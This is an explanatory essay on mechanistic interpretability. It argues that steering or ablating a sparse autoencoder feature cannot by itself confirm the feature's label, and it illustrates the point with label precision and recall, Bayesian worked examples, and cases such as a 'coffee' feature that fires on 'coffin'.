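# Why a sparse feature that changes a model's output may still be mislabelled

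## Background: sparse features, their labels and interventions on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the computations inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. In much of the work on language models since 2023, researchers train a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into a very large number of parts, called features. They give each feature a short description, called a label, and often check the label by turning the feature up or down inside the running model and watching what the model writes.

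The best-known case comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found a feature that fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and labelled it accordingly. When they forced it to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Whether this result proves the label correct depends on how people choose labels and on how the forcing changes the numbers inside the model.

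### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, much of this information travels through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. We write h for the list of activations at one token and one layer. The model's next token depends on h and other lists like it, so interpreting h would reveal a good deal about how the model computes its output.

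Reading h one number, or neuron, at a time often works poorly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a fixed pattern spread over many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than neurons, and the overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. On this view, interpreting h requires finding these directions.

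This explanation is disputed. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence, and instead blames flaws in its architecture and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they note that few current interpretability tools work with neurons. Most work with learned features, directions or separate models that describe activations in words.

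### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a shallow network with two halves. The encoder turns h into a code z, a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = encoder(h) = σ(W h + b)

Here W and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

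ĥ = b′ + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction of length one, zⱼ is the amount of it present, and b′ is a constant. Feature j therefore has two parts, an encoder that decides when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds. Training looks for weights that make the following sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity to encourage sparsity, and λ sets the balance between them. Training uses no list of concepts and no descriptions, so the resulting features are identified only by number.

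The reconstruction is never exact, so h = ĥ + e, where e is an error term. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. An average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. They treat the decoder direction as the better representation of the concept, because a good detector may rely on more than the signal of interest.

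A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it approximates one of the model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. It reads the layer's input and predicts the layer's output (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Its features therefore approximate a step of the model's computation, rather than describing a state of the model as an SAE's features do.

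### How a feature gets its label

Most labelling follows a procedure that, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025), goes back to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023. They ran text through GPT-2, recorded when each neuron fired, and had the larger GPT-4 describe the passages that produced the strongest activations. Researchers later applied the procedure to SAE features. Language models write most of the labels because a dictionary, the full set of an SAE's features, can contain millions of features, too many for people to go through by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out.

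The software first records a feature's value at every token in a large body of text. For one typical entry in Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, the sample was 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about two million tokens. The tokens where the value is above zero make up the feature's firing set. From these, the software keeps the snippets with the highest values, called the top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, drew the examples they displayed from the top 20.

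Many pipelines also list the tokens that a feature directly promotes as the next word. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the promoted tokens are those with the highest scores. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the top-activating examples as the standard way to characterise a feature, with the promoted tokens alongside them. A person or a language model reads the examples and tokens and writes a phrase to label the feature.

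The labelling model can have very little material to work from. In one common method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, it receives 24 tokens around each peak activation, the peak token itself and the ten output tokens the feature most favours. Lin (2025) introduced this method in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* because the older one, which did not use the favoured tokens, gave poor results on some features. The older method had described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. That feature's favoured tokens were all cities, and the new method labelled it "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token right after each peak was always an 8.

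A feature's label also depends on the labeller. Neuronpedia lists one feature in the first layer of the model Gemma-2-2B with two labels, "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. Both labels appear beside the same snippet, a line about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Lin acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails. The labels still circulate widely. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million explanations from its community in *The Residual Stream*.

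### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Labels matter most when researchers combine them to explain how a model reached an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the main method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers. They then built a replacement model by substituting these features for the original model's MLP layers. The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

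Half is not enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the reconstruction errors and keeps the attention patterns (the weights that govern how information moves between tokens) at their original values. Its output on that prompt then matches the original model's exactly, but they acknowledge that its mechanism may still differ.

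They draw an attribution graph from the local model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's direct contribution to the second, calculated as the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

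People then label what remains. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They also merged features that do the same job on the prompt into groups called supernodes. In one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three different features fired on the word "Digital", each in its own range of spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers drew the three as one box. Other boxes have labels such as "say DA_" and "say DAG". The labels read almost like a sentence from left to right, and without them a reader would see only numbered nodes and weights.

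The final step is to test the explanation on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every feature in a box and measured the effect on boxes downstream. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicted. They ran similar tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the sum 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would have predicted 92. They advise caution in interpreting such numerical patterns. Anyone can now run the whole sequence with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package that draws the graph and then sets features to chosen values.

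### Ablation, clamping and additive steering

An intervention changes a feature's value in the running model and lets the later layers compute from the altered activation. Three kinds are common.

Ablation sets the feature to zero. Clamping sets it to a chosen constant c. In both cases the researcher rebuilds the activation from the edited code and adds the error term e back unchanged. Everything except feature j's own term then cancels out, and the new activation h′ differs from h only by a multiple of dⱼ. Additive steering skips the code altogether and adds a chosen amount α of the direction. ("Steering" on its own can mean either clamping or adding.)

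As a toy example, let h = (2.3, 1.5) and dⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the feature's value on this token is zⱼ = 2.

| Intervention | Formula | In the example | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h′ = h − zⱼ dⱼ | subtract 2 dⱼ | (1.1, −0.1) |
| Clamping to c = 10 | h′ = h + (c − zⱼ) dⱼ | add 8 dⱼ | (7.1, 7.9) |
| Additive steering, α = 3 | h′ = h + α dⱼ | add 3 dⱼ | (4.1, 3.9) |

The interventions in the rows move h by different amounts but along the same line. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) also write interventions in this form in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, and include mean ablation, which replaces zⱼ with a reference average instead of zero. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to, so interventions need a little more bookkeeping.

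Clamping a feature to 10 raises it on a token where it was at 2 but lowers it on a token where it was at 12. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses additive steering for this reason, with α fixed at 1, and applies it only at the last token. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every token. They measured c in multiples of the feature's highest observed value, and the 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives their usual range as −10 to 10. At around 100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

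Alongside clamping, *AbsTopK* (2025) defines directional ablation, which is a separate operation despite its name. It removes the whole component of h along a direction, including any part that didn't come from the feature. In the toy case, it subtracts 2.58 dⱼ instead of 2 dⱼ.

Researchers then measure the result, which is also a number or a piece of text. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When they ablated one feature at every token except the first, the probability rose to 0.403. To compute that change, they needed the feature's values, its decoder direction and the rest of the model, but not the feature's label. Likewise, renaming feature j in the table from "bridges" to "San Francisco" would not change any of the figures.

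Before the calculation, a researcher picks a feature because of its label, and afterwards a person or another model compares the output with that label. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 2 how well each steered text included the concept named in the label. They argue that successful steering "would confirm" the features' true labels, since steering is a causal experiment and avoids the quirks of any one dataset. Templeton and colleagues sought to establish two claims about each feature: that the concept is reliably present when the feature fires, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. They tested the first by having a model rate about a thousand firings per feature against the label, and the second by steering. Yet they, too, regarded the steering results as compelling evidence that their interpretations matched how the model uses the features.

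An intervention tests a direction at a chosen strength. The feature's label is a phrase that somebody wrote after reading a small selection of the feature's firings. The label may still be wrong even if the output changes as it led us to expect.

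## What a label claims, and how it can be too broad, too narrow or wrong

A label is usually a phrase such as "references to coffee". We can test it once we read it as a claim that the feature fires on all inputs that fit the phrase and on no others. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed this reading for labels of single neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and it also applies to SAE features. For them, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for a set of strings that contains "2000" and "2001" but also "the year before 2002". Because this set is infinite, they tested a short list of its members, along with outsiders such as "pizza", on which the neuron should not fire.

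A label can be too broad or too narrow, and sometimes it is both for the same neuron. One neuron in GPT-2 XL had the label "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

### Label precision and label recall

Each direction has its own measure:

label precision = P(label applies | feature fires)

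label recall = P(feature fires | label applies)

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that the label covers. Recall is the share of the label's cases on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens in a sample of text, and these are exactly the names of citrus fruits in the sample. Four possible labels would score as follows.

| Label | Tokens it applies to | Of these, feature fires on | Precision | Recall | Verdict |
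|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "citrus fruit" | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | fits |
| "lemons" | 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | too narrow |
| "fruit" | 500 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | too broad |
| "breakfast" | 200 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | wrong |

A label is too narrow when its precision is low, too broad when its recall is low, and wrong when both are low. The label "lemons" loses precision because the feature also fires on limes and oranges, which the label leaves out, even though in ordinary speech a narrow term is a precise one. Neither measure is much use alone, because the label "text" would have perfect precision for any feature, and a label that described a single firing would have perfect recall.

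*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which scores SAE features on artificial data where the true concepts are known, uses precision and recall in the same way. Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. By the definitions above, 300 neuron labels that had scored well with GPT-4 had an average precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.64. These were early labels for neurons, so the figures are little evidence about SAE features today. They show, however, that a neuron can often fire on text its label doesn't describe, and often fail to fire on text it does, even when the label has scored well.

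Both measures also depend on how we read the label. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers a question mark. More than 30% of the labels in the collection they studied contained the words "related to", which make it unclear exactly what the label covers. Reading such a label broadly raises its precision and lowers its recall.

The usual labelling procedure is better at catching labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. The labeller works from the top-activating examples, so it can notice when a label leaves out most of them. Only passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature would show that the label is too broad, and the labeller sees few or none of these. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels do tend to be too broad,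 and that they also fail to capture features with several meanings.

### Coffee, exposure and Morocco in Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared labels with behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. For each feature they studied, they checked which words in short test passages activated it, then steered it and let the model write up to 70 tokens. A steering coefficient of 10 in their work means ten times the feature's direction, not ten times its highest observed value as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. They name features by layer and number, so 18/9463 is feature 9463 in layer 18.

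That feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its label well. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on coffee words in the German and Japanese translations. The researchers also wrote four groups of sentences, ranging from irrelevant to plainly about coffee, and the activation rose from each group to the next. With a coefficient of 2, the model's favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. With −2, a sentence about a Swedish breakfast item grown in Brazil ended in "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". The match still isn't perfect, since the feature missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema" and fired on part of the nonsense word "Covfefe".

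Feature 18/14711 has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fired on exposure to loud noise and exposure to new ideas, as the label predicts, but also on the exposure of a photograph. Steering at −10 changed both kinds of text. Advice on chemical experiments no longer mentioned protective glasses and turned to pouring chemicals properly. A sentence about the settings a photographer can adjust to change the "exposure" of an image continued instead with "way a picture looks". The label is too narrow because it leaves out photography. It may also be too broad, because if the feature responds only to the word "exposure", it will miss hazards described in other words.

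The label of feature 18/6893, "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", is also too narrow. The feature fired on "morsel" and "morals" as well as "Morocco". When the researchers steered it at +10, the model named Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa, as you would expect from the label. At +15, however, the model continued "My day starts" with a paragraph that used "morning" three times and never mentioned Morocco. This was a single continuation, and "morning" is unsurprising after "My day starts". The firing on "morsel" is better evidence against the label because it doesn't depend on what the model might have written anyway.

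The feature in the paper's title, 29/30028, has the label "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", so it fires on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". With the feature at −20, the model ended the sentence "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the" with "casket" instead of "coffin". The model still wrote about a burial but did not use the word that begins with "coff".

This label fails on recall too. In Llama, "coffee" is usually a single token, separate from "coff", and the feature did not fire on it in a passage about a barista. The paper's main text describes the feature as firing on coffee terms as well, but the highlighted passage in the appendix shows otherwise. If precision were also low, the label would be wrong. Precision depends on how often "coff" begins "coffin" rather than "coffeeshop". Yet when Ronge and colleagues steered the feature at +10 on the prompt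 "My favorite drink is", the model produced "coffee", so anyone who had run only that test would have accepted the label.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the coffin and Morocco features represent strings of letters, and that this undermines the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. Their conclusion concerns what SAEs find, but such features can still be labelled well. The coffin feature's existing label is inaccurate, but "words with the token 'coff'" is short, clear and easy to test.

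The most extreme case they found is a feature in layer 15 that has a label about climate change but fires on 96.67% of all tokens. Few tokens in ordinary text have anything to do with climate change, so the label's precision must be close to zero, even if the feature fires every time the subject comes up. They give no steering result for this feature.

### Dart, "Hates" and other labels that cover too much

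An over-broad label is easy to expose by writing text that fits it and checking whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to train a labeller, a language model that receives a feature's decoder direction and proposes several labels. A second model writes texts to fit each label, and training favours the labels whose texts activate the feature most strongly.

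One feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to fit this label, about putting a button inside an HTML template, produced an activation of zero. The new labeller instead named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text based on that label produced an activation of 135.54, well above the feature's highest recorded value of 80.589. The old label was broad enough to include Dart code, but it also included a great deal of other code that probably doesn't activate the feature.

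GPT-5 labelled a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" But the feature did not fire on "checks", "signs" or "sends" in the test sentence. The new label was film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing three invented titles of this kind scored 12.44, against a recorded maximum of 2.969. He et al. call the verb label plausible but spurious. By the definitions above, it is too broad rather than wrong, because "hates" is itself a third-person singular verb and the label may well cover every firing.

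He and colleagues report activations for these two features but no steering results. If a feature doesn't fire on one relevant sentence, that refutes the claim that it fires on all such verbs or all text about web development, but we can't tell from one sentence whether it fires on a tenth of them or almost none.

A more specific label isn't always a better one. The early version of the labeller described another feature as "HTML tags and their attributes". After one round of training, it labelled the feature as the opening tag for a table footnote, and after another round, as the tags for superscript text. The researchers had a model write ten sentences for each label and counted how many took the feature past half its recorded maximum. None of the sentences for the first two labels did, while all ten for the superscript label did.

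The same check can't detect labels that are too narrow. It uses only texts that fit the label, so it measures something close to recall and misses any firings outside the label. The text for the "Hates" feature consisted of film titles, so it can't show whether the feature would also fire on "she hates mornings" in a diary. If it does, the new label fixes one fault but is too narrow. He and colleagues saw signs of such a trade-off when they let the labeller choose among more candidates per feature. The texts triggered features more reliably, but the labels became worse at identifying what steering did to the output. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows a label's meaning.

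Labels can also include a qualification that doesn't match what the feature responds to. Layer 18 of Llama has five features with "coffee" or "cafes" in their labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own ten terms than the other four features did. Only two did. For "references to coffee and its cultural significance", a label that Neuronpedia credits to GPT-4o-mini, the terms included "Espresso diplomacy" and "Caffeine capitalism". The feature with that label scored 1.09 on these terms on a normalised scale, while the general coffee feature 18/9463 scored 4.16. The test therefore doesn't support the words "cultural significance", although it may not reflect ordinary usage, since few people write about espresso diplomacy.

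### Labels that name a companion of the trigger

A label is usually both too broad and too narrow when it names something that merely tends to appear alongside the feature's real trigger. For example, researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and keeping the features that differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain many uses of "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature found this way may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

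Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether candidate reasoning features track reasoning or just the words that often accompany it. They took the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. This alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. They then picked 248 features that had not responded and had Gemini 3 Pro write two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay", and paraphrases of real reasoning that should keep it inactive. Gemini found working counterexamples of both kinds for every feature, and none of the 248 met the researchers' standard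 for tracking reasoning.

Because the model was searching for counterexamples, the result shows that the label "reasoning" can fail in both directions, but not how often it does. In the original comparison, the same features had separated step-by-step solutions from web text fairly well. On a sample like that, the label could have respectable precision and recall, because the cue words and the reasoning occur together. Its scores would fall sharply only on text where one appears without the other. So whether a label counts as wrong under the definition above depends partly on whether the sample includes such text.

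Ma and colleagues also suggest why an SAE might favour the cue over the reasoning. A cue such as "wait" always looks much the same, so it can lie along one direction, whereas reasoning takes many forms and spreads over many directions. In the simplest case, with perpendicular directions and a sparsity penalty λ, the best code takes the amount present along each direction, subtracts λ/2, and sets any negative result to zero. If λ is 0.4, each amount shrinks by 0.2. A cue of size 1 along one direction becomes 0.8. A reasoning component of the same total size, spread evenly over 100 directions, has only 0.1 along each, so the code sets all of them to zero. This idealised model leaves out how real SAEs train, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments rather than as proof.

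Steering doesn't necessarily expose the mistake. Ma and colleagues point out that boosting a feature for "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often and change the style of what follows, whether or not the feature has anything to do with reconsidering an answer. A reader who expects a reasoning feature could easily take this as success. In a small test, they steered three of the top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B, and accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The interventions clearly affected the output, but we'd also expect accuracy to fall if they simply disturbed the model.

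### Where a mismatch comes from

These are chosen examples, so we can't use them to estimate what share of labels is faulty. Ronge and colleagues present theirs as a warning against generalising from good cases and don't claim they are representative. They also found labels that held up, including ones for expressions of regret, for phrases like "would have" and for lists. He and colleagues picked the Dart and "Hates" cases to illustrate the strengths of their method. On average, over 300 features in layer 15 of Llama, texts based on the default automatic labels took the feature past half its recorded maximum 34% of the time, compared with 58% for texts based on their own labels. These figures give a rough sense of scale, but they aren't estimates of recall, because a feature can fire well below that mark.

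A label can fail to match its feature for several likely reasons, each of which calls for a different response. The describer may have erred, in which case a better phrase exists and someone needs to find it. Dart and the "coff" feature are the clearest examples. Or the feature may mix several concepts, in which case we shouldn't expect a single phrase to cover it. Ronge and colleagues raise the possibility that the exposure feature combines several human concepts that English expresses with the same word. It might equally just detect the word "exposure", which would mean the describer erred.

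The feature may also have a consistent trigger that people have no short phrase for. The Morocco feature may be an example. "Words containing 'mor'" is a fair summary, but in the highlighted passage the feature also fires on some tokens that contain only "or", and no stated rule determines which ones. The feature that fires on nearly every token may be another example. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal notation, such as a programming language, where ordinary words are too vague. A one-line program could state the "coff" rule exactly, but formal notation would help less with a feature whose rule nobody has worked out.

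Trying to repair the label is the way to tell these cases apart. If one new phrase covers the feature's firings and little else, the describer made a mistake. If the repair needs two unrelated phrases joined by "or", the feature probably mixes concepts. If every new batch of firings adds another exception, there may be no short phrase that fits, although failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

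## Why a successful intervention cannot by itself choose between labels

Steering the coffin feature made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Anyone who takes this as proof of the label "references to coffee" is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The feature's label is L.
2. If L is right, steering the feature should produce output that fits L.
3. Steering the feature does produce output that fits L.
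4. So L is right.

Researchers seldom write the argument out, but many use it. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) explain that the company's earlier steering experiments served "to verify our feature interpretations" by testing whether the output changed "in intuitive ways", as it had with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Neuronpedia introduces steering in its attribution graph tool as a way to "verify our circuit hypotheses". Ronge and colleagues suggest that this habit is so common because researchers who depend on automatic labels count on steering to catch the bad ones.

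The argument is invalid because the first three statements can be true while the fourth is false. Wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler could have wet it. A successful prediction can still support a hypothesis, but only to the extent that rival hypotheses predicted something else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that interpretability researchers state which alternative explanations remain compatible with their evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's description as a hypothesis and ask whether it separates the intended property from the alternatives.

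A failed test isn't decisive either. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have redundant pathways, so removing a feature it uses may change nothing. The second step of the argument is therefore only a rough expectation.

### A worked example with three labels

An example with invented numbers shows how little a success may tell us. Suppose a feature has three candidate labels, "coffee", "the string coff" and "hot drinks", and we start with no preference among them. We turn the feature up, prompt the model with "My favorite drink is", and count the test as a success if the model answers "coffee".

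All three labels lead us to expect a success. We give it a probability of 0.90 if "coffee" is right. If "the string coff" is right, 0.85 seems fair, because few other drinks begin with those letters. For "hot drinks" we choose 0.80, since the model might say tea. Bayes' rule then multiplies each label's starting probability by the probability it gave to the result, and rescales so that the total is one:

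P("coffee" | success) = (⅓ × 0.90) / (⅓ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.85 + ⅓ × 0.80) ≈ 0.35

Next, we run the unmodified model on a sentence about a funeral and find that the feature fires on "coffin". That would be very surprising if the correct label were "coffee" or "hot drinks", but not if it were "the string coff".

| Label | At the start | Probability of steering success | After the success | Probability of firing on "coffin" | After the firing |
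|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" | 33% | 0.90 | 35% | 0.02 | 2% |
| "the string coff" | 33% | 0.85 | 33% | 0.95 | 96% |
| "hot drinks" | 33% | 0.80 | 31% | 0.02 | 2% |

The steering success shifts the probabilities only slightly, and towards the wrong label. The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the probabilities that two labels give to the same result. The steering result favours "coffee" over "the string coff" by a ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. The firing on "coffin" favours "the string coff" over "coffee" by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Other plausible figures would lead to a similar conclusion as long as the three labels made similar predictions about steering.

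Successful steering would be much stronger evidence against a label such as "tennis". If we had started with four equally likely labels and the result had a probability of 0.05 under "tennis", the success would have cut the probability of "tennis" from 25% to about 2%. But whoever wrote the label had already read the feature's top-activating examples, so "tennis" was probably never a candidate. The labels that fit those examples tend to resemble one another and often predict similar output.

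Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence for a feature's description separately from evidence for its role in the model's mechanism. To support a description, they ask for correct predictions about when the feature fires on unseen text, and their highest grade requires near misses and counterexamples. They count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a claim about the feature's role.

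### Swapping Texas for California in an attribution graph

The same problem arises when researchers steer a whole group of features in an attribution graph. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

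Their graph showed both routes. Features for "Dallas" activated a group that the researchers labelled "Texas", and features for "capital" activated a group they labelled "say a capital". Together, these two groups raised the probability of "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to the features that promote "Austin".

To test the longer route, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features were active for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, clamped the "Texas" features to −2 times their original value and switched on the "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results for this swap and four others:

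| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Likeliest answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is a much better experiment than turning up one feature and looking for its topic in the output. The answer changes to a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the label "California", and the word depends on the other half of the question. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They rely most on the change in the final answer, because their method guarantees some of the changes in intermediate features.

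The swaps rule out several accounts of what the "Texas" group represents, but not all. The table below lists what we would expect under each account, assuming the "California" group does the same job for California.

| What the "Texas" group might represent | Expected answer after the California swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Something the answer doesn't depend on | Austin | ruled out |
| A US state, with no indication of which | no particular capital | ruled out |
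| The state of Texas | Sacramento | survives |
| Texan government and politics | Sacramento | survives |
| Cities and landmarks in Texas | Sacramento | survives |
| The answer "Austin" | Sacramento | survives |

The successful intervention doesn't rule out the last account, because features that stood only for the answer "Sacramento" would produce "Sacramento" too. A different intervention counts against it. In Neuronpedia's demonstration with a similar prompt, suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas". If the "Texas" group stood only for "Austin", we'd expect the model to keep answering "Austin", or at least have no reason to expect "Texas".

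The other three surviving accounts differ on when the features should fire. Testing the features on a report on a Texan election, a list of Dallas museums and a recipe for Texas chilli would help to tell the accounts apart, but no swap on the Dallas prompt does. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe the features as representing distinct Texas-related concepts, grouped by their shared function on this prompt, and call their short labels "very rough interpretations". The label "Texas" may therefore summarise one computation well even if it is too broad for every feature in the group.

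Swapping a whole group of features also can't show that each one has the right label, because a mislabelled feature could contribute little and leave the result unchanged. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* gives an example of rival labels for one feature, taken from a graph of the Dallas question in the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. The feature's automatic label was "AssemblyCulture", a term from software code. The paper's method measures each feature's activation on short, varied prompts, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and it relabelled this one "(texas) related". As support, the paper cites a Texas government document that strongly activates the feature and contains both "Texas" and "Austin". The document is a reason to doubt "AssemblyCulture", but it fits "Texas", "Austin" and "government documents" equally well. Swapping a group that included this feature wouldn't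 show which of these labels is right.

### Interventions on which labels disagree

Some interventions do choose between labels, such as suppressing the coffin feature in a sentence about a funeral. If the label "coffee" were right, suppressing the feature should have left the word "coffin" in place, but the model wrote "casket" instead. Suppose this result had a probability of 0.90 under the label "the string coff" and 0.05 under "coffee". It would then favour the string label by 18 to 1, far more than the drinks prompt could favour either label.

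Lindsey and colleagues used a test of this kind to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes. The model completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line that ends in "rabbit". It might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word, or before it started the line. Steering should work at different positions under these two accounts, so they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" at each token position in turn. The intervention affected the final word only at the line break before the second line, which is good evidence that the model had already planned the rhyme there. A single success at the end of the line would have fitted either account.

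An intervention can be as informative as any other test if somebody has thought of a rival label and found a prompt where the two labels imply different results. But additive steering can't separate labels that differ only in what makes the feature fire, because it adds the decoder direction and doesn't use the encoder. Imagine two features with the same decoder direction, one of which fires on every mention of coffee and the other only on coffee in recipes. Adding either one at the same strength would give identical results on every prompt.

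Ablation does depend on the encoder, because it changes nothing where the feature is inactive. A researcher could use it to show that the recipe feature plays no part in a conversation about cafés, but it would be simpler to read zⱼ on that conversation, which requires no intervention.

One success may be weak evidence, but many successes can narrow the choice of labels if they vary in the right way. In the invented example, each success on a drinks prompt favours "coffee" over "the string coff" by a factor of only 1.06. It would take about 68 successes in a row to provide as much evidence as one firing on "coffin", and they would all favour the wrong label. If "the string coff" is right, occasional failures would eventually reveal it, since that label predicts slightly more of them. But on average, it would take more than 300 trials to provide as much evidence as the single firing.

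Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if each trial were independent. A model that answers "coffee" to "My favorite drink is" will probably also answer "coffee" to "Every morning I drink", whichever label is right. Ten prompts about drinks therefore give less evidence about which label is right than a set that also includes prompts about a funeral and a pot of tea, and a passage about coffee that never uses the word.

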